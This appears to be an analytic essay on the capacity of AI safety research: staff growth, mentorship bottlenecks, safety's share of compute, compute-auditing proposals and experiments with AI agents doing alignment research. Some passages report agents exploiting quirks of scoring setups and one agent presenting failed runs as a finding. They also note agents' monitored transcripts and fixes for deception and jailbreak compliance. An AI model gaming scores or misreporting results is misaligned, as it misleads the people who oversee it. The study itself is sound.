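Safety staff could be growing quickly and still be a shrinking share of the people who work on AI. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 by 2025, or 78% a year if that took four years. This is a poor comparison with McAleese's 21% for safety staff across a whole field, because it covers everyone at one very successful company.

A better comparison would apply one method to both groups. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has done part of the work. It defines AI development jobs as those that need specialised skills and contribute directly to building AI systems, and has trained a classifier to find them in US job postings from January 2010 to February 2026. Someone could search the same postings for safety jobs. This would measure demand for new staff rather than the number employed, but it would do so for both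 groups.

For now, counts of papers allow a closer comparison between safety research and AI research as a whole than counts of staff do. The number of machine-learning papers has roughly doubled every two years, which is growth of 41% a year. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found nine safety papers for 2019 and 954 for 2026, growth of about 95% a year. Papers linked to the safety organisations and funders it tracks rose from five to 150, or about 63% a year. Growth from such a small base is easy to exaggerate, and some researchers may now use the word "safety" for work they once would have called something else. Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with the common claim that safety research is growing more slowly than AI research as a whole.

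Growth looks slower at the companies that build frontier models. The Future of Life Institute counts technical safety publications that could help avert large-scale risks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind together published 22 in 2023, 34 in 2024 and 38 in 2025. They published 20 in the first five months of 2026, a rate of 48 a year. These companies may also do safety work that they don't publish. Outside researchers can't easily do the same work, because they rarely have the same access to the models. Anthropic, for example, reserves deeper access for a very limited number of testing partners.

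Staff numbers are a poor measure of how much safety research gets done. McAleese gave two extreme examples: the Apollo programme needed about 400,000 people, and the law of universal gravitation needed one. OpenAI published nine papers on the institute's list in 2025, while Anthropic published 20. Yet if Olson's figure is right, OpenAI had about 200 safety staff a few months later, more than Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined. People who improve filters or investigate abuse may do valuable work without writing papers, but adding 100 of them would do little to help a developer find out whether its model is deceiving it.

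### From interest to leadership

A newcomer to technical safety research usually has to learn to run experiments, win a place on a training programme, work under a mentor and find a job. They then need years of experience before they can choose research problems for others. When interest in AI safety grows, the number of applicants therefore rises long before the number of people who can lead a team.

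Many AI safety research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet between 2,000 and 2,500 people should complete a fellowship in 2026. MATS, one of the best-known programmes, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. Each cohort has more than 100 fellows and more than 50 mentors, and the programme runs at least three application rounds a year. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* describes a smaller programme for AI governance, whose three-month fellowships had a record 74 participants that year.

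Most graduates of the best AI safety programmes seem to stay in the field. MATS has reported that 80% of its participants from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, and that 10% founded organisations. A review of several programmes also found a figure of about 80%, though its author warned that it might be unreliable. The share who stay is probably smaller for short or remote programmes.

The field seems to be short of jobs rather than trained people. If the technical field has 620 FTEs and grows by 21% in a year, it adds about 130 posts. If 80% of 2,000 fellows want to stay, 1,600 people are looking for work. This comparison is crude because some fellows attend more than one programme, others go back to university, and departing staff have to be replaced. But even five times as many openings would be enough for fewer than half of those 1,600 people.

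In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders to find out why organisations were not hiring more people. The main reason was a lack of senior researchers. Each can supervise only a few juniors well, so even organisations with money to spend hire only people who need very little help. Managers also rely heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trust, since a bad hire would use up scarce supervision. At some large organisations, internal head count limits prevented hiring even when teams had room for more people. Interviewees expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years as AI took over more routine work.

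A shortage of mentors can limit how fast the field grows. Suppose every senior researcher supervises two juniors at a time, about the ratio at MATS, and a junior takes four years to become senior. If 80% of the juniors stay, each senior produces 1.6 more in four years, so the number of seniors grows 2.6-fold, or 27% a year. If only half of the seniors supervise anyone, growth falls to 16% a year, and if they all take on three juniors, it rises to 36%. Money has little effect in this example unless it leads more seniors to supervise, shortens the four-year training period, or brings in experienced people from other fields.

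People who are not leading researchers could do some of the supervision. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) describes research management as a substantial bottleneck, and argues that experienced project managers and executive coaches can do it well with some knowledge of the field. The posts are hard to fill partly because people who care about AI safety tend to want to do the research themselves. In interviews for *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024), organisations with 10 to 30 staff already gave priority to good managers and communicators. Hiring more managers would free some of senior researchers' time, though a manager without research experience cannot tell a junior researcher whether an idea is worth six months of work.

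### Whether good applicants are scarce

METR has had trouble hiring even with high salaries. In August 2026, it had 35 staff and advertised pay of up to $503,000 a year, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of Business Insider's reporting. Beth Barnes, who founded METR after leaving OpenAI, said it could raise the money it needed and would ideally be many times larger, but couldn't find enough suitable people. METR researcher Neev Parikh said the shortage limited how many questions the team could study, especially about what happens inside models as they reason.

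McAleese put METR's staff at 31 in 2025. If that was accurate, METR grew by only 13% in about eleven months, while demand for its work rose sharply. Assessing four developers at once as thoroughly as it assessed Anthropic in October would take the equivalent of 10 full-time staff, more than a quarter of the organisation.

METR may not be typical. It refuses money from frontier developers and their employees, and it cannot offer shares in a fast-growing company. Chris Painter, its president, said pay was otherwise similar to the developers', and he expected clear regulation to persuade more of the developers' staff to join. Accounts differ on where METR's staff come from. One employee has written that only two or three colleagues had previously held full-time jobs in technical AI safety, which would mean that METR mostly brings new people into the field. Another observer recognised about half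 the names on its staff list as people who had been around AI safety for years.

*New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews, 18 of them with experienced professionals trying to enter the field. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. A hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who looked ready to advance, yet organisations left positions open for months. One senior applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team.

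The interviews also help explain the caution. Some candidates with impressive CVs did badly on sample work, and others could not discuss experience they had listed. Applicants complained that employers looked for familiarity with the AI safety community and struggled to judge careers outside it. Most of those interviewed were still trying to enter the field, so the article probably gives more weight to their frustrations than a survey of employers would. It is still good evidence that a job can stay vacant while hundreds of people want it.

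Waiting for the right person can make sense if a poor hire would do enough damage. Suppose a quick process takes two months and picks someone unsuitable 30% of the time, while a careful one takes eight months and does so 10% of the time. Over two years, the quick process gives an average of 15.4 months of good work (22 × 0.7) and the careful one 14.4 (16 × 0.9). The careful process is better if an unsuitable employee also wastes more than five months of colleagues' time. An organisation with few senior staff could easily lose that much, but one with spare managers might do better to hire quickly and accept more mistakes.

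Barnes and the rejected applicants can therefore both be right. Many people want to work on AI safety, and some of them are good, but few can work independently from the first month. Recruiting more beginners would mainly increase the number of people waiting for a place.

### Work that more people can share

A large supply of capable staff would speed up some safety research more than others. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguishes parallel work, which many people can do at the same time, from the serial work Yudkowsky described. Studying the behaviour of existing models is mostly parallel. Soares thinks finding the right concepts for understanding minds and goals is much more serial, because a field may need a generation of researchers to master one set of ideas before someone can replace it with a better one.

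Soares illustrates this with an imaginary alignment problem that takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 split into five-year pieces, which 180 people could finish in five years. The other 100 form four pieces that each take 25 years, no matter how many people join in. If AGI is 26 years away, bringing it two years closer is fatal, even if the faster progress in AI somehow completes all 900 person-years of parallel work.

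Under these assumptions, the field could wait until five years before the deadline, hire 180 good people and still finish the parallel work, which is 90% of the research, on time. Four people would finish the serial work if they started 25 years before the deadline, but 4,000 people who started 20 years before it would not.

Soares chose the numbers to make a point, and admits that real research is more complicated. The weakest assumption is that extra people cannot shorten the serial work at all. Several teams could try different approaches to the same step, and the field could build on whichever succeeded first, although each added team would help less than the one before. If a single team is equally likely to take any length of time between 15 and 35 years, it takes 25 years on average. The fastest of nine independent teams would take an average of 17 years, and the fastest of 99 would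 take 15.2.

The distinction matters over shorter periods too. The hypothetical developer's 100 staff needed 1.4 years for each generation of models. Suppose 0.4 years of that goes on steps that have to happen in order, and the staff can divide the rest freely. With S staff, the work then takes

0.4 + 100 ÷ S years.

If a faster pace leaves nine months for the work, the developer needs 286 staff, compared with 187 if all the work could be done in parallel. If the steps that must be done in order took nine months by themselves, the developer could not finish in time however many people it hired.

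New staff also take time to become useful. Suppose each newcomer does half a normal workload for the first six months and takes up half of a colleague's time. A hundred people who arrived at the start of the nine months would then add 25 person-years of work instead of 75. If recruiting them took the first eight months, as long as it took for the senior applicant above, they would add no net work to that generation of models.

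A developer could expand its safety staff faster by reassigning its own engineers. They already know its systems, and MATS found that developers rely heavily on such people to build safety measures into products. Reassigning them would help less with research that requires years of specialised experience, and it would slow the capability work they left. That slowdown would give safety staff more time, but a company afraid of losing its lead would have a strong reason not to reassign them.

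## How much compute and money go to safety

Safety researchers need compute for training small models to test ideas and for running large ones for hours to look for bad behaviour. A developer has to take that compute from capability research or from paying customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and states that demand has historically exceeded capacity.

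### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute in the week of 13–20 July 2026. It released the estimate in September with its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers how much of the company's research is done by AI and how well the company oversees its AI agents.

Anthropic based the 6% figure on one week's compute use, separating safety research from the rest. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, says the company did not count work that improves both safety and capability as safety research. It also excluded the compute that runs its safety classifiers, which belongs to a different part of its budget. Both choices lowered the figure, so Anthropic calls it a conservative estimate.

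The denominator covers only research and development, not the chips that serve customers, so safety's share of all Anthropic's compute must be smaller. Gan cites one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers. If Anthropic divided its compute the same way, and all of that 73% was research, a rough estimate is that safety research would get about 4.4% of the total. At Anthropic's recent spending rate of almost $40 billion a year, that would be roughly $1.7 billion a year, or $34 million a week.

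A single week may also be unusual. If safety research uses 6 units of compute every week and all research uses 100, safety's share is 6%. If a large training run ends and the total falls to 60 units, safety's share rises to 10%, even though safety research still uses 6 units. An average over several months would be less affected by such changes.

Press reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of research compute that went to AI-led research, while IT之家 describes it as safety's share of the compute within AI-led research. EconoTimes' version seems more likely, because Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents and would need to measure that share to limit it.

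Anthropic warns against treating the 6% as a measure of its whole safety effort, since safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. This is reasonable, because a researcher who spends a month reading transcripts may do valuable work with almost no compute. But a developer could use the same argument to excuse any low figure, so the share is most useful for tracking one developer over time. If Anthropic's share fell from 6% to 3% while its counting methods stayed the same, the company would have to explain why.

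OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not seem to have published any comparable figure, so nobody can tell whether 6% is high or low for the industry. Anthropic notes that comparing developers would require a common method and independent checks.

### Two benchmarks

The best-known promise of compute for safety is OpenAI's July 2023 pledge to dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The pledge covered a fixed amount of compute, not a fifth of whatever OpenAI would later own. If OpenAI's compute has since tripled each year, as its spending on compute has, it had 27 times as much by July 2026, and the pledged amount would be only 0.7% of the total. The percentage would be higher if "secured" included chips ordered but not yet received. If OpenAI had four times as much compute on order as in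 use when it made the pledge, the figure would be about 3.7%.

OpenAI probably did not give the team even that much while it existed. Jan Leike, who led it with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI disbanded the team the same month. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received close to the promised amount and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly rejected its requests for chips. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could in principle still keep the pledge through its other alignment work, but it does not appear to have published figures that would let outsiders check.

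In 2024, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called on developers to spend a much larger share, at least a third of their AI research and development budgets, on safety and ethical use. These budgets cover salaries and other costs as well as compute, and "ethical use" includes work that Anthropic may not have counted.

Even so, a developer with Anthropic's 6% would have trouble reaching a third. If compute takes up 80% of its research budget, safety's 6% of that compute is 4.8% of the budget. If the developer also spent the remaining 20%, including every researcher's salary, on safety, it would reach only 24.8%. It could reach a third only by giving safety more compute or by counting more of its existing work as safety. For instance, if work that serves both purposes used another 27% of research compute, a developer that counted all of it as safety would already meet the target.

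### Where safety research ends

Much of the disagreement about safety's share of compute and money comes from work that can make models both safer and more capable. Learning from human feedback is a familiar example. Similarly, a method for finding errors in a model's reasoning could help one researcher catch deception and another train a model that is better at mathematics. Developers have good reasons to do such work, but they can also label ordinary product research as safety if they want to look responsible.

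One way to define safety research is by its purpose. Work on human feedback would then count if the researchers wanted to make the model safer, but outsiders cannot easily check their intentions. Another way is to classify work by its effects, which are easier to observe but often unclear until long after the experiment.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition for rules that would limit the compute developers use to make AI more capable. Such rules are one form of pacing, which means slowing capability growth so that safety work has time to catch up. They set three requirements:

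- A large cut in the compute spent on "capabilities activities" should slow AI progress substantially.
- The definition should still work if companies change or relabel their activities to avoid it.
- Reasonable experts should mostly agree on how it classifies an activity, even if they disagree about how much the activity helps capability.

Counting everything a developer does as capability work would satisfy all three, but Westover and Sheffield reject this for two reasons. Developers could not use the compute they saved to improve safety. They would also have less reason to serve the public, and serving the public spreads power and knowledge of what models can do. The proposal therefore exempts some activities, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". Regulators could drop either or both of these exemptions if auditors found the activities too hard to judge.

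Under the proposal, the definition will misclassify some work, but counting harmless work as capability is better than leaving capability work outside the limit. The proposal also treats activities that need little compute as negligible. A researcher could still think of a better training method under such a rule, but would need capability compute to test it at scale.

Under this preference, a technique with a negative tax would probably count as capability research. If the limit were tight, it would have to compete with ordinary capability projects for the remaining compute, while a safety technique that made the model no more capable would be exempt. That may be acceptable for a rule meant to slow progress, but it would be a poor way to decide which safety research is most valuable.

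Whether to count mixed work as safety depends on what the number is for. Someone who wants to know whether safety researchers have enough compute might include it, since those researchers benefit from it, while someone who wants to limit capability growth should count it as capability. A developer can publish separate figures for pure safety, mixed work and pure capability, and let readers combine them. If those were 6%, 20% and 74%, safety's share would range from 6% to 26%, depending on how much of the mixed work a reader included.

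### Logging and auditing compute

A definition is of little use if nobody can check how a company applied it. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic argues compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Outsiders can detect and count chips much more easily than ideas, but determining what a job running on those chips is for is harder than counting them.

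Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to find out, in four steps.

The company records every job that runs on its chips and sorts the jobs into research, answering customers, internal use of models, and monitoring. Each record includes the type of chip, the chip-hours used, and who ran the job. Records of research jobs must also include the code, the data, and any agent that started the job. For customers' requests, the company notes whether the answers are later used for training.

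The company converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. AI and human reviewers then separate capability work from the rest. Any job that helps capability counts as capability work, even if it also helps safety. The company estimates its idle compute separately, including spare chips, downtime and new equipment not yet in use.

Perhaps every two weeks, the company publishes how it divides its compute, along with its methods, its conversion rates and an estimate of the error. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it classified as non-capability work, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it used.

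**Auditing.** An outside auditor checks the disclosure. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish it where false statements carry a penalty. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later moving to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation.

The conversion rates between chips can affect whether a company appears to meet a target for safety compute. A company might use 100 old chips for safety and 100 new ones for capability research, where each new chip does the work of three old ones. Safety then gets 25% of the compute. If the company counts each new chip as only two old ones, safety appears to get 33%, enough to meet Bengio's target, even though the company's use of its chips hasn't changed.

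The random sample is a good defence against large-scale mislabelling. If 10% of the compute that a company reports as non-capability work is capability research, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the 30 sampled projects is mislabelled (1 − 0.9^30). If only 2% is mislabelled, the chance falls to 45%. An auditor would also have to recognise the project as capability research, which may be difficult if the company wrote the description.

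Dean and Larsen give invented figures for a company before and after it deliberately shifts compute away from capability research. In their table, they count answers to customers as capability research if those answers are later used in training.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Capability research | 66% | 20% |
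| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Other research uses about 6% of research compute before the shift, almost the same as safety's share at Anthropic, and about 35% afterwards. Most of the increase comes from cutting capability research, because other research gains only seven percentage points of the company's total compute. "Other research" may also include narrow product development, so safety's share could be lower than these figures.

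Dean and Larsen acknowledge that the basic version of their proposal would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown. Companies could, for example, misclassify capability work or run it on compute outside the audit. In their judgement, auditors could use additional measures to limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to evade them, though nobody has yet built such a system.

Suppose the 6% means six percentage points of a company's total compute. A company that reported using 20% for capability research might actually use 26%, or 1.3 times as much. In Greenblatt's formula for research progress, with labour unchanged, this would speed up progress by about 13% (1.3^0.45). That error would weaken a limit on capability research without making it useless. But it would make a reported 4% for safety almost meaningless, since the true figure could be anything from zero to 10%. An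 audit with this margin of error could confirm a large cut in capability research much more reliably than a small commitment to safety.

Access may be another obstacle, because a log of every research job would reveal what a developer is working on, which is valuable information to competitors. Since the final percentages reveal far less than the logs, a compute auditor could work under terms like those METR had at Anthropic, where the company could redact confidential details. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations monitor these metrics inside the company.

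### Money outside the developers

Safety research outside the developers relies heavily on philanthropy. There seems to be no published total for 2026, but individual grants give an idea of the scale. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, one of two groups OpenAI brought in to investigate after its agents breached Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving. On the rough estimate above, Anthropic's safety research would use about $36 million of compute in one week.

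Other programmes are smaller. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers around $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe, with most grants between $100,000 and $2 million. Developers also fund some outside research, such as Thinking Machines Lab, which offers up to $50,000 in credits per grant for projects on models whose weights are public (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Credits of that size can pay for useful experiments on small models, but not for a researcher's salary.

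Governments do not appear to have published a combined figure for 2026 either. In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute and its partners launched an alignment research fund of about £15 million, which would cover only a few days of Anthropic's safety compute.

Philanthropic funding could grow very quickly. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects wealth from AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which Berger compares to four or five Gates Foundations. This projection covers all causes and depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares, which Anthropic has since done. If 2% of the money went to AI safety, the field would gain $800 million a year. At $400,000 per post, including overheads, that would pay for 2,000 posts, almost twice the roughly 1,100 that McAleese counted across the field in 2025.

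The same source of money could shrink just as quickly. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely frontier developers are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person Chen consulted got an estimate of 10% from Claude but would have guessed higher. Chen also suspects that major funders outside the developers have much of their wealth in AI. For example, if a foundation had $8 billion of its $10 billion in AI shares, an 80% fall in those shares would leave it with $3.6 billion. If it gave away 5% of its assets each year, its grants would drop from $500 million to $180 million.

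Another of Chen's commenters suggests this might not matter much, because safety funding would be less valuable if AI had stalled. Slower progress would indeed give researchers more time. But markets can fall while the technology is still advancing, and organisations that close during a crash cannot quickly reassemble their teams when it ends. A funder could reduce the risk by selling some AI shares early or by paying several years of grants in advance.

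Dependence on AI wealth also affects who can criticize the companies independently. Stan observes that outside scrutiny of frontier AI increasingly depends on the valuations of the companies being examined. METR refuses money from frontier developers and their employees, so it could not accept much of the expected increase in funding. An evaluator that does accept it may need to show that its donors cannot influence its findings.

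Funders already seem to be looking for people to give money to. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* calls for founders to launch ambitious safety initiatives and describes "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns".

### Compute per researcher

Safety research can change a great deal even if its share of a developer's compute stays constant, because total compute grows much faster than the safety staff. Suppose that total compute grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, safety's share stays at 6%, and safety staff grow by 21% a year, the rate for the technical field as a whole. Compute per safety researcher then roughly doubles each year (2.5 ÷ 1.21 ≈ 2.07).

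| Years from now | Safety compute | Safety staff | Compute per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.21 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 1.46 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 1.77 | 8.8 |

The leading developers have been growing faster than this. Compute per researcher would grow about 2.5-fold a year if compute tripled annually, as OpenAI's spending has, and 3.3-fold if it quadrupled, as Anthropic's has. Such rates may be hard to sustain, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone already used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Compute per researcher would also grow more slowly if a developer hired faster. If its safety staff grew by 60% a year and its compute grew 2.5-fold, compute per researcher would grow only 1.6-fold.

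If the share holds, people look like the scarcer input. Suppose a developer spends $1.7 billion a year on safety compute and employs 150 safety staff at $1 million each, including overheads. If Greenblatt's formula applied to safety research, 10% more staff would cost $15 million and raise output by 5.4%, while 10% more compute would cost $170 million and raise output by 4.4%. A dollar spent on staff would therefore raise output about 14 times as much as a dollar spent on compute. A developer in this position should want to hire many more people. If it doesn't, it probably can't find good enough candidates, doesn't value the extra research, or believes that safety work depends more on compute than the formula implies.

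The last of these could be true because researchers have to run or train the newest model to learn how it behaves, and that may take far more compute than its predecessor did. If the compute needed for one experiment also grows 2.5 times a year, a constant share is enough for the same number of experiments every year. With 21% more staff, each researcher gets 17% fewer experiments. Researchers who can use small models will have plenty of compute, but those who study frontier models may still struggle to get enough. Leike's team apparently ran short even though OpenAI's total compute was growing rapidly.

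A developer could also spend the extra compute on AI agents that do part of a researcher's job. People would still have to check some of the agents' work, and more compute would not give them more time to do it. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer inspection, and that the 50 or so with the highest priority go to a person. If each took half an hour to read, one employee could review those 50 in under a week, but reading all 100,000 would take 1,250 people working full-time.

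## Tests of whether AI can do the safety research

A developer that cannot hire enough safety researchers could have AI systems do much of the research. An economic argument and, since 2026, some experimental results support this plan. The plan keeps safety work on pace only if AI speeds up safety research about as much as it speeds up capability research.

### Leike's argument

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike argues that a performance tax matters less for an AI system that does alignment research than for one sold to customers. Customers can switch to a cheaper rival, but a safety team can keep using an expensive system as long as its work is good.

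Suppose an untaxed AI could do the alignment work for a new model for 1% of the model's development budget. A performance tax of 1,000% would add ten times that amount, bringing the cost of the work to 11% of the budget. Even a tax this large would raise the developer's total costs by only about a tenth.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure. With the same tax, work that would cost 6% of the budget, which was safety's share of Anthropic's research compute in one week of July, would cost 66%. Leike thinks that even a hundredfold tax could be acceptable, but that would turn 1% into about 100%, as much as the model itself. A developer could afford such a tax if the untaxed work were far cheaper, or if it had to do the work only once. Leike considers a one-off solution that would keep working for every later model. That would be affordable if its total cost, including the tax, were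 less than the money humanity could raise in time.

Leike adds that if every generation needs new alignment work, the performance tax on the next generation must not be much higher than on the current one, or the taxes will compound. If the tax multiplied the cost by 11 in each of two generations, work that started at 1% of the budget would cost 121% of the second model's budget. If each generation added only 10% to the cost, ten generations would raise 1% to 2.6%. More capable models are harder to monitor, which is a reason to doubt that the tax will stay level.

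Developers can accept extra expense more easily than delay. They can use more chips to run an agent that needs ten times the compute, but an agent that takes ten times as long on sequential steps delays the release. Leike therefore wanted to keep the development and time-to-deployment taxes low and to start building automated alignment research as early as possible.

### Agents with a score to improve

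Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision. The problem is to train a strong model using the answers of a weaker one, much as people may one day have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

(strong model after weak teaching − weak teacher) ÷ (strong model at its best − weak teacher)

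If the teacher scores 50 on a test and the strong model could score 80 but scores 65 after weak teaching, the share of the gap recovered is 15 ÷ 30, or 0.5.

Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days improving four published methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents proposed and tested their own ideas, shared results on a forum, and recovered 0.97 of it in five days. The agents' work cost about $18,000, including the training runs, which is less than the maximum of $23,000 that Udinmwen reports for an OpenAI researcher's use of coding agents in a single day.

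The agents worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working eight hours a day for a week would have worked 112. A report by the American think tank IFP describes their time budgets as similar, which is true only in calendar days. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in a later study, the 112 hours would cost $16,800. The agents therefore scored four times as high for roughly the same money, but an hour of their work was not necessarily better than an hour of a person's.

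The agents' methods transferred unevenly to kinds of task they had not been developed on. The best one recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second best recovered 0.75 on mathematics and made the model worse at code. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. This is weak evidence that such methods fail at scale, because Anthropic tested only one idea, with simple scoring. But Anthropic also warns that agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

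A larger experiment followed in August. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 could fix ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They trained models with 2 billion to 7 billion parameters, and each attempt took about half an hour on one chip.

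Each behaviour had three to five benchmarks. If a model started at 40% on one of them and reached 85%, it had closed 75% of the gap to a perfect score (45 ÷ 60). The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which drops sharply if an agent neglects any one benchmark. Fractions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43.

The agents also had to find fixes with a low performance tax, because the evaluation rejected methods that damaged general knowledge, mathematics or instruction following. But this check was lenient, since it rejected a method only if the trained model's error range lay entirely below the original model's. If each score had a margin of error of 3 points either way, a 5-point loss would pass.

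In all ten cases, the leading method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and almost all of them reduced the bad behaviour in tests with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke it.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers each spent up to eight hours devising a method. On all seven behaviours with a human idea to compare against, the best agent method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods each had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

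Anthropic's summary of the study makes the difference between the agents and the human researchers look larger than it was. It reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but the 20% is the average of six people's proposals. According to the same summary, Claude's best method was only 20% ahead of the best human proposal, which suggests that this proposal closed between 60% and 70% of the gap.

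The cost figures support Leike's argument. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the cost of chips for training, compared with $150 for a human researcher. A 1,000% alignment tax would raise the agent's cost to about $44 an hour, still less than a third of the human rate.

Anthropic also tested a small version of Leike's plan, in which a weaker model helps to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not had most of its alignment training. Sonnet used about 2,400 training examples to close 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times as efficient as its production procedure, but the production procedure has to handle far more than ten known failures. No one tested whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

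### Work without a score

Most researchers have no score they can check within an hour to see whether an idea worked. Epoch AI tested models on tasks its staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average.

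By November, none of the six models that Hong (2026) tested for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's capability index. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in a system that has to judge its own research.

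A model can score 65% and still produce almost no work that is ready to use. If a task has ten requirements and the model meets each one 65% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all ten in about 1% of attempts. At 82%, it meets all ten in about 14% of attempts. Real requirements are not independent, but the example illustrates why modest gains in these scores could bring a sudden increase in finished work.

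In the October test, GPT-6 Astra made a mistake that would be especially harmful in safety research. In a pilot experiment, it gave the models it was studying too few tokens, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. If the experiment had measured how often a model misbehaves, and the agent had counted empty answers as good behaviour, a true rate of 10% would have been reported as 7.8%, making the model look safer than it was.

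Studies differ on how much human guidance agents need. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that people still play a pivotal role when agents create benchmarks, especially in coming up with ideas. The results are compatible because the tasks differ. Chen and colleagues had already chosen the benchmarks. An agent that can try 150 methods against a fixed score can make up for mediocre ideas, whereas someone creating a benchmark has to decide what is worth measuring.

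### Safety and capability compared

Suppose AI makes capability research c times as fast and safety research s times as fast. In the earlier inequality, the time between generations falls from G to G ÷ c, and safety work takes W ÷ (S × s) years. Safety work keeps up when

W ÷ (S × s) ≤ G ÷ c + D.

The table applies this to the hypothetical developer with 100 safety staff, 140 person-years of safety work per generation, one generation a year and an accepted delay of three months.

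| Speed-up of capability research | Safety speed-up needed if the accepted delay stays at three months | Safety speed-up needed if the delay shrinks in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.12 times | 1.12 times |
| 2 times | 1.87 times | 2.24 times |
| 4 times | 2.80 times | 4.48 times |

If AI doubled the speed of both kinds of research, this developer would keep up as long as it still accepted a three-month delay. If faster progress proportionally shortened the delay it would accept, speeding up both kinds equally would not be enough.

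No published measurement seems to give s and c for the same company. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but there is no comparable index of safety. The experiments on separate tasks are hard to compare. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a training method that matched a recent human discovery they had not seen. Fable 5 achieved none of the human method's gains, while GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% on a generous reading and 15% after allowing for the slower training its method required.

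How well AI does may depend more on the difficulty of the chosen task than on whether it concerns safety or capability. Agents recovered 97% of the gap in Anthropic's April experiment, which makes AI seem better at safety research. But the capability agents had to improve on a strong existing method, in a field where companies have already tried many ideas. On an easier kind of capability task, Anthropic's models have made training code run about 52 times as fast.

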